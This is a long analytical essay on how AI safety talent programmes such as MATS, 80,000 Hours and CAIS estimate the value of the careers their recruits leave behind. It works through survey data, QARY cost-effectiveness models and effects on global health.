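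Two years later, in an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours still called staff time its largest cost but no longer gave a figure. It said its earlier estimates relied on a survey about the value of staff that it no longer trusted for this purpose, and left donors to make their own judgement. 80,000 Hours knew its own staff well, so if it couldn't reliably value what they would otherwise have done, doing so for thousands of readers would be much harder.

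### What MATS participants would have done instead

At the start of its Winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 participants what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. It reported that 24% would have done independent research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) without a mentor, 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, 21% would have worked for a technology company on something else, and 13% would have taken classes. It is unclear whether these groups overlap, because the summary in MATS's retrospective says participants could give more than one answer, but the quoted question allowed only one.

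If they don't, 37% of the scholars would have been working on AI safety that winter anyway. MATS took nothing from these scholars' old fields, and AI safety gained only what MATS's support added to their work. One of them expected to do similar research "more independently and with less mentorship". Others described ordinary software jobs or PhD research. One would have looked for a research engineering job at an AI laboratory, but added that this might not have been realistic.

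The question covers a single winter, which is the right period for someone who goes back afterwards. For someone who stays in AI safety, you would need to know what they would have done over the following decades. Two biology students who would otherwise have spent the winter in classes would give MATS the same answer, even though one might eventually have become a vaccine researcher and the other might have gone into AI safety after graduating.

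An example with invented values shows how much this matters. Among 100 scholars with these answers, 37 were already doing alignment research. If MATS adds 2 units for each of them, with no loss elsewhere, that is 74 units. The 21 from technology companies add 94.5 units if a is 0.5, N is 10 and O is 1. With the same a and N, the 13 students add 58.5 units if their O is also 1, but only 6.5 if their careers would have been nearly as valuable as AI safety work and O is 9. Changing the students' O from 1 to 9 therefore lowers the total from 227 units to 175, leaving out the 29 scholars who gave other answers.

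MATS also asked former participants how low a stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and MATS paid $4,800 that winter. About a third would have come for nothing. Some explained that they had savings or a job to return to, or expected to earn little while changing fields. These answers reflect what participants themselves gave up to attend, but not what anyone else lost, since a person on a modest salary at a malaria laboratory might accept a small stipend and still leave very valuable work behind.

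Later, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. The 72 who replied in early to mid 2024 were 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which makes 78% together. The share among all participants may be lower, because those who had returned to their old fields had less reason to fill in a survey about AI safety careers. It would be about 36% if none of those who didn't reply were in alignment research, and about 90% if all of them were. MATS said it was separately tracing where everyone had ended up, which would narrow this range.

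Most of the survey's questions about influence concerned what people had done in AI safety. For example, 78% of respondents said their published research possibly or probably would not have appeared without MATS. Respondents were also asked whether MATS had made any of their job offers or publications worse, or left them with weaker skills and credentials. A few reported losses. One said their relationship with their PhD supervisor had suffered slightly because they had gone away to do unrelated work. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their machine learning job. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that doing so was an improvement.

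These are mostly losses to the participant. The only person from an old field mentioned in the answers is the supervisor, whom nobody surveyed. The survey does show that many moves are partial. One former participant had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to build it around an idea from MATS. Another was doing postdoctoral research on other topics and thinking about alignment in their spare time, and a third was about to pause a PhD indefinitely to join Anthropic. Their old fields lost different amounts of work, and the first participant's field may have gained something.

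### How 80,000 Hours has treated the old career

80,000 Hours advises people on careers, so it has had to consider what they would otherwise have chosen. By December 2013 it had recorded 107 "significant plan changes". A change counted only if the person said 80,000 Hours had altered their likelihood of pursuing a particular mission, cause or next step by at least 20%. According to *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, staff also had to be able to roughly describe the person's old and new plans. Most of these people had been heading for what 80,000 Hours called conventional careers, such as corporate jobs without donating, academia, teaching or non-profit work.

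One of its estimates came close to calculating N − O. Staff assumed that each person had redirected a fifth of their work over the next four years, which for 107 people makes about 85 years of labour. 80,000 Hours had used 13 years of labour and enough money to pay for about five more. The project would therefore break even if the redirected work became about 20% more valuable than it would have been. This method counts only the improvement over the old career, so a move between two equally valuable jobs would count for nothing.

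The method left out replacement in both fields and attributed every change entirely to 80,000 Hours. It also relied on 80,000 Hours' own research for the claim that its recommended careers were likely to be several times as valuable as conventional ones. There was no other evidence that the improvement was 20%.

By 2016, 80,000 Hours was deducting the value of the work people might otherwise have done for one kind of career change, the move into earning to give. Fifteen of its largest donors reported what they had given and expected to give up to 2019, and how much of this they owed to 80,000 Hours. They attributed about £6.7 million to it, or 4.5 times the organisation's costs. Some of these donors might otherwise have done useful work directly, and 80,000 Hours guessed that subtracting the value of that work would reduce the value of the donations by no more than 50%, leaving them worth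 at least about 2.25 times the costs.

It gave three reasons for the limit. First, all the donors surveyed believed they were doing more good than they otherwise would have. Second, many would have had similar careers but given less, or given to less effective charities. Third, one had left software engineering to become an entrepreneur and was probably having more direct impact as well. It added that some of the donors might have become academics and possibly done more good that way. The second reason is the strongest, because someone who stays in the same career and gives more has displaced hardly any other work. The first is much weaker, since people who have just changed careers to do more good will nearly always believe they are doing more good.

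The same document shows a problem with measuring the value of a forgone career only in donations. 80,000 Hours claimed some credit for the existence of Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that collected money from poker players. The charity had raised about $1.15 million, from which 80,000 Hours subtracted $127,000 in direct costs and $60,000 that its staff could have donated if they had earned to give in finance or a similar career. But Tobias Pulver, who helped set up the charity, told 80,000 Hours that he would otherwise have worked on global poverty in government or for a non-profit. The $60,000 included nothing for that work, which may have been worth less than the donations or much more.

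By 2018, 80,000 Hours was rating every career change it counted at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The rating was based on how much more good the person would do than in the career they would otherwise have had, multiplied by an adjustment for how likely the change was to happen anyway. 80,000 Hours reduced the estimate further for people who would have made the move later without help. These adjustments could remove anywhere from 20% or less to 80% or more of the value.

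For the career changes it rated highest, 80,000 Hours interviewed the person and usually asked donors and relevant organisations what the increase in impact was worth. If someone had started AI safety research, for example, it would ask a couple of AI safety researchers to guess the person's potential. Those researchers were well placed to judge the value of the new career, although they had an interest in the growth of their own field, but they would have known little about the value of the old one. 80,000 Hours gives no example of asking a recruit's former colleagues what was lost when the recruit left, so its own staff would have had to judge that.

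80,000 Hours also began recording moves that had made things worse. By the end of 2018 it had rated four people −1 and one person −10, a total of −14 points against about 6,000 positive ones. It said it had probably missed many of the bad outcomes. Its definition made them hard to find, because it counted a plan change only if the person expected to have more impact as a result.

80,000 Hours measures its advisers' results in DIPYs, a unit for years of high-impact work. According to *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, each full-time adviser produced 10.5 DIPYs in 2017, compared with 3.6 in 2018 and 4.0 in 2019. 80,000 Hours suggested several explanations, including that it had been more forceful in 2017 about encouraging people to work on AI safety. It thought it had probably pushed some of them too hard.

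80,000 Hours had also underestimated how good some of these people needed to be. In early 2018, leading AI safety researchers told it that a technical researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. It settled on a top ten programme in its published advice, but some people it had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations with a lower standard. It pointed out that their machine learning degrees would also prepare them for AI policy, engineering or earning to give. Those options protect the recruits, but a machine learning degree would be less useful to a physics department or a health ministry that had hoped to employ them.

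Among the problems 80,000 Hours associates with its 2019 review, *Our mistakes* lists being "overly credulous" about how easy it is to cause career changes and not sceptical enough in checking. The organisation then moved towards a simpler measure, the "criteria-based plan change". This means that someone has taken a different job or graduate course, and that there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. *80,000 Hours Annual Review — November 2020* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 of these and 11 net new "top plan changes", which came from detailed case studies.

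The new measure is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a person has changed jobs. But it counts a doctor who becomes an AI policy researcher the same as an advertising executive who does. It also counts every move that meets the 30% threshold equally, whether the programme had a 30% or a 90% chance of making the difference.

More recent figures mostly count people arriving in new jobs. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported running 491 candidate searches for employers since 2023, and knew of 24 hires that its searches had influenced. It also reported that its job board had led 142 people to jobs or other opportunities in 2024. The review was deliberately brief because 80,000 Hours wasn't raising money, so it may have made other estimates without publishing them. In its *Half-year update* (2026), the total from the job board rose by about 181 after staff surveyed 91 employers and checked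 other sources.

That survey helps estimate N. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came from the job board. An employer that finds most of its best candidates elsewhere would often have had someone good to hire anyway, so the job board adds less. A similar survey of employers whose staff left through the job board would help estimate O.

The careers recruits leave have become more relevant to 80,000 Hours since early 2025, when it began to focus on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. It now contacts and advises talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, and its job board staff spend somewhat less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare. Some people in those fields will therefore hear more about AI jobs and less about good jobs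 in their own field, and every resulting move into AI can count as a success.

### Where recruits come from

80,000 Hours has published enough detail about some of the people it advised to show which careers they left. It considered the seven in its 2018 review and appendix among its best results.

| Recruit | Earlier work or plan | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Corporate, environmental or prison law | AI policy research |
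| Cassidy | Medicine, then public health | Biosecurity research |
| Michael Page | Law, while earning to give | AI policy |
| Habiba Islam | Consultancy, after training as a barrister | Administration for two Oxford research institutes |
| Caleb W | Housing and transport policy in New Zealand's government | Degree in security studies, aiming at US policy work on existential risk |
| Carina Prunkl | Academic philosophy of physics | AI ethics and governance |
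| Zac Kenton | Theoretical physics | Machine learning research, aiming at AI safety |

The losses in the table could vary widely. Islam had pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000, so some of what she gave up would be easy to measure in money. Caleb W was already committed to reducing existential risk when he asked for advice. He thought without 80,000 Hours he would probably be taking a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or still working in its government, so the loss to housing policy might have been small or temporary. Cassidy had been a doctor for four years, and 80,000 Hours guessed she would otherwise have stayed out of biosecurity for at least several more years.

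Cassidy's case also shows that biosecurity, like AI safety, recruits people from other work. 80,000 Hours chose these seven examples to illustrate its success, so they show where recruits can come from, but not in what proportions.

The earlier data suggest that academia was a common source of recruits. 80,000 Hours compared people who had changed their plans with readers who hadn't and with other graduates of leading universities. It concluded that it had made its readers much more likely to go into finance or effective altruist organisations, and "a lot less likely to go into academia". But that was in 2013, when a third of those who changed their plans were earning to give and few were going into AI safety. People who read 80,000 Hours and want to do more good may also differ from other graduates in ways that its advice didn't cause.

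The evidence suggests that AI safety recruits are mostly students and people with technical training. About 48% of the scholars at MATS in Winter 2023–24 were studying for a degree. Of all scholars, 28% had or were working towards a PhD, 30% had or were working towards a master's degree, and most of the rest had a bachelor's degree or were in college. MATS told applicants that the ideal candidate would have postgraduate-level research experience in a subject such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. It also wanted to attract more experienced researchers and engineers, which would raise N but probably also O.

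These figures classify people by qualification, not field, so a biologist and a computer scientist with the same level of degree are counted in the same category. A programme that asked applicants for their subject and last employer could report how many people it had recruited from biology or public health. Applicants' CVs may well include this information already.

Bergal collected the stories of eight people who do what she considers important work, and all of them came across effective altruism or the idea of dangerous AI by the time they were at university. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, was given a book about superintelligence in his first week as a student in 2015. He later started a machine learning PhD to prepare for AI safety work, then paused it and joined MATS, so his move wasn't a loss to machine learning. By contrast, Ryan Kidd, who now helps to lead MATS, was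 doing a PhD in physics. His concerns had moved from climate change activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI risk, so climate change and nuclear risk may each have lost a future researcher or campaigner.

Most recruits seem not to have started the careers they gave up. Those careers still count as a cost, since many students who enter AI safety from mathematics or physics could otherwise have had good careers in research, industry or another cause. The surveys also don't show whether mid-career recruits are rare or are missing from fellowship records because senior people often join organisations directly through hiring rounds.

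### How far to trust the answers

Nearly all of this evidence depends on people saying what they would have done, and some will want to please the organisation that asks. About a quarter of the 107 people in the 2013 analysis knew the staff personally, and 80,000 Hours thought they were more likely to overstate its influence than to understate it. They might overlook how much other effective altruist groups would have influenced them anyway. Others might understate it because they don't like to admit that someone changed their mind, or because they heard an idea from a friend who had got it from 80,000 Hours. Averaging many answers cancels out errors in opposite directions, but not a bias that most people share.

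An AI safety researcher who has been happy in the field for five years may remember their old job as duller and less useful than it seemed at the time. MATS reduced this problem by asking its question at the start of the programme, although scholars had already decided to come by then. When MATS asked former participants about stipends, it warned that they were answering with hindsight and that it could never hear from people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. The sample for displaced careers likewise leaves out people who turned down a place because their old work was too important to leave, though they could best describe what recruits give up.

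Recruits can describe only their own part of O, even if they are honest and remember everything. They are unlikely to know how good their replacement is, so a programme would also have to ask the old employer. A recruit might give their former manager's name, and a short email to that manager a year later would be enough.

Training programmes could track rejected applicants to estimate, rather than guess, what recruits would otherwise have done. MATS accepted 63 of its 429 applicants for Winter 2023–24 and said that those it only just rejected were generally quite talented. It could check what those people were doing two years later. If most were working in AI safety, then MATS changed few careers and took little talent from other fields. If they were in physics departments, software companies or hospitals, their jobs would show the kind of careers that successful applicants gave up. The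 comparison would be inexact, because applicants who narrowly missed a place might be a little weaker, and some could have joined a similar fellowship elsewhere.

Choosing at random between equally good applicants would remove the difference in ability between those accepted and those rejected. 80,000 Hours said in its 2013 analysis that it might run a randomised trial of its coaching, which would have measured the coaching's influence on people's careers without asking them to guess. It had enough demand for a trial by 2018, when 3,800 people signed up to its waiting list for advice and it spoke to 217. A trial that recorded the jobs both groups took would estimate the coaching's effect and show which jobs went undone, though someone would still have to decide what those jobs were worth.

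80,000 Hours may soon be able to collect more of this information. In August 2026, it advertised for someone to run the database it uses to find candidates for employers, and to improve the information it holds on them (80,000 Hours, 2026). If the database lists each candidate's present job, staff could see which employers are likely to lose people before suggesting any names. The database wouldn't cover everyone, since roughly half of the people hired for the roles 80,000 Hours searches for had never been in it.

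## What happens when a cost model values the old career at zero?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that does research and field-building, commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it choose between programmes. MATS and 80,000 Hours asked recruits what they would otherwise have done, whereas the CAIS models use assumptions about how much research participants will do over the rest of their careers, with and without the programme. The models count an old career only if it was research that helps AI safety, so they value medicine, government and malaria research at zero.

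### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at their peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI systems failing on inputs designed to fool them.

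*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies this unit to four programmes for students. It calculates a participant's expected QARYs as

QARYs = e × b × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × v(t) × q(t) dt

where t runs from 0 to 60 years after the programme starts. Here is what each factor measures, with its value in the example that introduces the model:

| Factor | What it measures | Value in the example |
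|---|---|---|
| e | Type of researcher, where a research scientist is 1 | 0.02, for a 2% chance of becoming a scientist |
| b | Ability, where the average machine learning researcher is 1 | 1 |
| h(t) | Share of a full research year worked at time t | 1, from year 2 to year 60 |
| r(t) | Relevance of the topic, where adversarial robustness is 1 | 1 with the programme, 0 without |
| p(t) | Productivity compared with the person's peak | 1 |
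| v(t) | Value of research at time t compared with research now | 1 |
| q(t) | Probability that the person still works in AI | 1 |

CAIS preferred this unit to a direct estimate of how much a programme reduces the risk of catastrophe, which would need strong assumptions about how research affects that risk. The number of people a programme reaches and the topics they go on to study are easier to check.

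A programme's benefit is its participants' QARYs with the programme minus their QARYs without it. This subtraction mostly accounts for attribution, because if a student would have gone into AI safety anyway, their safety research appears on both sides and cancels out.

In the example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years and work until year 60, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist whether or not the programme runs. Each produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it. The benefit is 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

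Valuing the old research at zero is an assumption, and changing it changes the result. The first row below is the published result. The other rows are new calculations that change only the value of a year of the old research.

| Value of a year of the old research | Total QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Relevance is the number of hours of adversarial robustness research that CAIS would trade for an hour of research on the other topic. A funder with wider interests could apply the same definition to vaccine research. If they would trade two hours of vaccine research for one hour of adversarial robustness research, they would enter 0.5 and find the programme half as cost-effective as published.

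CAIS's fuller models give some old research a value above zero. One of them covers the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition about harmful behaviours hidden in AI systems, known as trojans. CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already spent half their research on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. The competition raised the average to 5.15, so the model counts the difference of 0.1 as its benefit. But relevance measures only what a topic does for AI safety, so if the old topics included software that helps doctors read X-rays, the model would leave out its value to patients.

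### Paying an established scientist to switch

CAIS compared its student programmes with a hypothetical alternative called "Scientist Trojans", which pays $500,000 for a research scientist to work on trojans for a year. The scientist has ten times the average ability and would otherwise have worked on a topic with a relevance of 0. Multiplying an ability of 10 by a relevance of 10 gives 100 QARYs. Small reductions for productivity and for research done later in the year bring this to 84, or about 170 per $1 million.

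If the old research had a relevance of 1, the move would improve relevance by 9 instead of 10, and the benefit would fall to about 76 QARYs, or 150 per $1 million (again a new calculation). This is a 10% reduction, as the 1/k rule gives for a tenfold improvement.

The 8 QARYs deducted are still a substantial loss, nearly as many as the 8.7 produced by CAIS's other hypothetical alternative, funding a PhD student to work on trojans for five years at a cost of $250,000. The deduction is this large because the scientist's exceptional ability made the old research ten times as valuable too. When a model values the old research at zero, ability raises only the gain, so recruiting more brilliant people always looks better, wherever they come from.

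The ability figure of 10 is doubtful. One reader of the post found every ability setting at 1 in the public code and asked where the 10 came from. The thread contains no answer. With average ability, the benefit would be about 8.4 QARYs before any deduction for the old career.

### When the recruit would have become a professor

CAIS values an hour of a professor's research at ten times an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's at a tenth of a scientist's. It counts someone who has just finished a PhD as about 0.67 of a scientist on average, because they may go on to any of these jobs.

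With these weights, the model can show a loss to academia even if the funder cares only about AI safety. Suppose a student would have become a professor working on adversarial robustness, but a fellowship persuades them to become a scientist at a safety organisation and work on trojans. They would have produced 10 × 1 = 10 QARYs a year as a professor and produce 1 × 10 = 10 as a scientist, so the programme gains nothing. If they instead become an engineer at the safety organisation, they produce only 1 QARY a year and the field loses 9.

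Most programmes would not place all their recruits in this position, since few students become professors. But even a small chance can matter, because a 5% chance of a professorship is worth half a scientist. After CAIS added the weights and the chances of getting each job, the estimated benefit of its student group fell from 180 QARYs to 170, which may reflect a slight loss of this kind. The estimates for its other three programmes rose.

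The model counts the loss of a future professor only if the professor's topic has some relevance to AI safety. A future professor of epidemiology has a weight of 10 and a relevance of 0, so the model values the loss at zero.

### Losses outside research

CAIS acknowledges that the QARY framework implicitly places no value on the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. If a civil servant leaves a health ministry for a job in AI policy, the model counts neither the policy work nor the loss to the ministry. The two errors cancel only if both jobs were worth the same. If the civil servant becomes a safety researcher instead, the model counts the new work in full but still omits the ministry's loss.

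The model also assumes that the programme has no effect on participants who never become scientists, who make up 98% of participants in the simple example. This leaves out anyone who gives up an old career and then fails to become a researcher. Suppose one of the ten had planned a career in public health, but the programme persuades them to study machine learning. They fail to find a research job and end up writing software for an advertising company. If each year of the public health work would have been worth 0.2 QARYs, the loss over 58 years is 11.6 QARYs, which cancels the whole benefit of the programme.

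The model also leaves out replacement. It counts all of a new scientist's research, although a safety organisation might have hired somebody else for the post, so the gain is too large. It also has no term for whoever fills the scientist's old job, so if a funder gives the old career a value and forgets this replacement, the loss will be too large.

The factor q(t) reduces the total for researchers who leave AI. Someone who works on AI safety for ten years and then moves into biosecurity stops producing QARYs when they leave, even if their new work is valuable. But the model usually subtracts nothing for the work people give up to move into AI.

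CAIS suggested partly addressing the narrowness of its unit by setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. A funder could decide, for example, that one QARY is worth three years of an experienced malaria researcher's work. A programme that produced 20 QARYs and took 30 such years from malaria control would have a net benefit of 10 QARYs. The rate would be a guess, but funders who divide their money between AI safety and global health already make a similar judgement.

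### Discounting one career and not the other

CAIS assumes that research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today. At that rate, you would need about six years of research eight years from now to match one year today. CAIS discounts later research because new research topics often grow exponentially, and a person who joins a field of three researchers can influence its direction far more than a person who joins a field of 300. It thought even a 30% discount was plausible. Others argue that the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI models than exist now, in which case later work could be worth more.

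The discount greatly reduces the value assigned to students' research, because they do most of it many years after the programme. In the simple example, it would reduce 58 years of research to the equivalent of about 2.9 years today. For the real programmes, the discount and the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI together cut cost-effectiveness by a factor of 20 to 70.

CAIS's reason for the discount applies to a young, fast-growing field but not to nursing, since patients in thirty years will need care as much as today's patients do. If you discount the AI safety career at 20% and the old career not at all, the simple example breaks even when a year of the old work is worth only 0.05 (2.9/58) of a year of adversarial robustness research done today. The break-even value rises to about 0.17 if you discount the old career at 5%, and to 1 if you discount both careers at the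 same rate.

A funder who values the old career but uses one discount rate for everything will therefore tend to underestimate the loss. The effect is smaller for recruits who work on more important topics. CAIS considers some safety topics 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which raises these break-even values a hundredfold. The effect is also smaller for mid-career recruits, who start contributing sooner, though their old fields lose more at once.

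### When is zero close enough?

Valuing the old career at zero is reasonable when the old employer can easily find someone as good or when the old work did little for anyone else. The hypothetical fellowship that recruits computer science students from software companies probably meets the first condition, and Neel Nanda's expected career in finance may meet the second.

Valuing the old career at zero is also accurate enough when the new one is worth vastly more. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to estimate how much more an AI safety career is worth. The student was choosing between AI safety and starting companies to earn money for charity, so they had to put a value on the alternative.

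The calculation estimates that a new graduate could do research for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrives, and counts this as about 1.7 quality-adjusted years because juniors produce less. It assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%, and that 70% of the graduate's contribution would have happened anyway. It then multiplies the reduction in risk by 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. The result is equivalent to giving about $5.1 million a year to the best global health charities, which save a life for roughly $4,000.

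A doctor who saves ten lives a year that nobody else would have saved does as much good as $40,000 of those donations. On the student's figures, moving this doctor to AI safety would multiply their impact by about 130, so the deduction for the old career is under 1%. But if you count only the eight billion people alive now, the multiplier falls to about 11 and the deduction rises to 9%. So whether zero is a close enough value for the old career depends partly on how much you value people who don't exist yet.

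The post is weak evidence for any particular multiplier. The student used an AI model for much of the calculation and found no data for the 5% or the 30%. In May 2026 the student corrected the risk of catastrophe taken from the forecasting group Samotsvety from 0.75% to 25%, and said other numbers were probably wrong too. A member of the group replied that the right figure would only strengthen the case for AI safety work. Another commenter pointed to a bigger omission, the chance that safety research does harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. If a recruit's research does harm, the loss of their old career adds to the damage, and a model that values that career at zero leaves out this loss.

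### When zero changes the ranking

A funder choosing between programmes may not need to know the old career's value exactly. If every programme's recruits give up work worth 10% as much as their new work, every programme's estimated value falls by 10% and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some programmes' recruits give up a larger share than others.

The four student programmes illustrate this. They were the Atlas Fellowship, which ran a ten-day programme for high-school students; MLSS, a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates; a student group at a leading university; and stipends for undergraduate research. The participant numbers in the table are approximate and inferred from published figures. The last column is a new calculation that deducts 0.1 QARYs per participant for lost work, an average that includes those who don't change career.

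| Programme | Cost | Participants | QARYs per $1M, published | QARYs per $1M after deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 24 | 340 | 290 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 155 | 140 | 99 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 55 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 112 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

MLSS goes from four times as cost-effective as Atlas to slightly less cost-effective than Atlas. It produces only about 0.12 QARYs per participant, so the deduction removes nearly all of its benefit. This assumes that MLSS students give up as much as Atlas students. They probably gave up less, since CAIS thought the course had changed their research relatively little. The stipends and the student group remain much more cost-effective than both.

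The ranking of students and established scientists is easier to reverse. "Scientist Trojans" comes out ahead, at about 170 QARYs per $1 million against 140 for the student group. If the scientist's old research had a relevance of 2, "Scientist Trojans" would fall to about 134, below the student group, provided the students gave up nothing of value. More generally, valuing the old career at zero favours programmes that take people from work they are already good at.

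### Are the models still in use?

CAIS warned against relying on its numbers, which it described as first-pass guesses. Someone had filled in most of them second-hand after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them for consistency. The people who ran the Atlas fellowship were too busy to discuss its figures, so CAIS leaned towards optimism to compensate. It said that switching between two plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The old career isn't negligible just because the estimate is that uncertain. If the new research is worth a thousandth of the estimate, the old career could easily be worth more.

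Little public evidence shows that anyone relied on the CAIS models in 2025 or 2026. A reader of the post asked whether CAIS had changed its programmes because of the results or still used the approach, and the discussion shows no reply. CAIS had already replaced MLSS with another course by the time it published the post.

Others have used the unit, though. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research wrote *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* for the organisers of the camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams. They estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. In the comments, one of the team converted this into QARYs. Ten good years of research for $30,000 would be 333 QARYs per $1 million, which the commenter thought was similar to CAIS's estimate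 for MLSS. CAIS actually estimated 19 for MLSS, or 1,000 before adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount. When someone else called the 333 far too optimistic, the team member applied CAIS's 20% discount, assumed that only half of the recruits become scientists, and got about 75.

Neither of the team's figures deducts anything for the recruits' old work. Arb examined 101 participants and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. That was a sensible way to avoid claiming too much credit, but it also selected the people whose backgrounds were furthest from AI. They were more likely to have left a different kind of career, which makes the omission more important. Arb could have asked those eight what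 they had been doing before.

The larger funders seem to reason differently. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* draws on conversations with individuals in the field as well as surveys. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a more recent post about how programmes measure their effects, found that only 80,000 Hours came close to reporting what its placements had changed. The post also cites a review by Weronika Żurek suggesting that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers, and infers that junior researchers are probably the least scarce. If that is right, the CAIS models would now overvalue many junior researchers, who compete for limited supervision, and would assign no value to the operations staff and grantmakers the field needs. Valuing the old career at zero would also be harder to defend for those recruits, since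 anyone experienced enough to fill such a post is probably already doing a demanding job.

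## What do global health and biosecurity lose?

In the CAIS models, the loss to malaria control or vaccine research is zero. To estimate the loss, a funder would need to know how many people leave this work for AI safety and how much of the work stops when they go. There are no good figures for either. There is better evidence on how people in effective altruism have changed their minds about which causes matter most, and on what happened in rural Uganda when a large aid organisation hired health workers away from the government.

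### Which causes people in effective altruism prefer

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, where global health used to be the most popular cause. When the EA Survey began collecting the community's ratings of causes in 2015, global health and poverty was clearly first. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) found that AI risks had caught up with it. Of the roughly 1,850 people who gave ratings, 35% rated AI risks a top priority and 30% rated global health and poverty one. Only AI risks and animal welfare were rated higher than in 2022.

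Global health is still popular. When respondents divided up the movement's resources, they gave about 37% to causes that help people in the near term and 35% to causes concerned with the long-term future, including global catastrophes. But highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to near-term ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% to long-term causes and 45.8% to near-term ones. An earlier round of the *EA Survey* found a similar gap, with 47% of the highly engaged putting only a long-term cause first and 13% putting a near-term one first. Highly engaged people are probably the most likely to choose a job for the sake of a cause, so their preferences are a better guide to careers than the average.

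AI's rating may have risen because some people changed their minds, because newcomers joined for AI, or because people who care about global health drifted away and stopped answering the survey. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter described talking to people in global health at the movement's conferences who were no longer sure they belonged there. The commenter added that these people have many other organisations to go to. If someone stops attending the conferences but keeps working on tuberculosis, global health loses nothing, but the survey results would still shift towards AI.

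Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that analyses the survey, reported that 42% of respondents in 2019 had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, or about 24% of all respondents. Among the same group who changed, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

People often change their favourite cause without changing jobs, though. If a software engineer who gives to malaria charities decides that AI matters more, global health loses donations but no labour. The share who left a job in global health is probably far below 24%, but we can't tell from the survey how far.

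80,000 Hours also shifted more of its attention to AI in early 2025. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation said it thought artificial general intelligence might plausibly arrive by 2030. It planned little or no further research into careers outside AI, and accepted that those areas would be "more neglected" as a result.

The change was one of degree, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in it. It kept its older articles online and continued to list other jobs, though more selectively. It said that some people trying to do as much good as possible should still work on something other than AI.

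The new focus will mostly affect people who haven't chosen a career yet. Suppose 80,000 Hours used to help ten readers a year into global health and now helps none. Nobody has left a job, but global health gets ten fewer recruits a year. If five of them go into AI safety instead, their careers have been displaced in the usual sense. If the other five become management consultants, global health has lost them too, but a count of AI safety recruits wouldn't include them.

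Something similar may be happening at universities. MacAskill said in October 2025 that AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups on campuses. An effective altruism group usually introduces students to several causes, including global health, while an AI safety group focuses on one. This is one well-placed person's impression, though, and some of the students would have chosen AI anyway.

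Employers notice a loss of newcomers much later than they notice resignations. If a senior analyst leaves a health charity, the charity notices within weeks. If the most promising graduates stop applying, it still fills every junior post, but with slightly weaker people. It may not notice the loss until perhaps ten years later, when it needs someone to lead a team and the people who would have been best at it are working on AI. The surveys and the changes at 80,000 Hours are evidence of this slower loss, but they provide very little evidence about whether experienced people are resigning from global health.

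### Is global health short of money or people?

The loss from a departure depends on whether the employer is short of people or money. Suppose a charity pays a programme manager $60,000 a year, and her work saves 20 lives a year. If she leaves and the charity can neither replace her nor find another good use for her salary, the loss, O, is 20 lives a year. If the charity is short of money, it can spend her salary on bed nets. At roughly $4,000 per life, that would save 15 lives a year, so O is 5 lives a year.

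The 2025 aid cuts left global health with much less money. GiveWell, which researches and recommends grants to cost-effective health programmes, reported forecasts that US global health aid might fall by about 50% in the 2026 fiscal year, though it had initially feared a 90% cut. Its researchers also heard that countries had lost access to their own data systems and that health programmes had laid off staff. The staff losses were especially clear when GiveWell visited Zambia.

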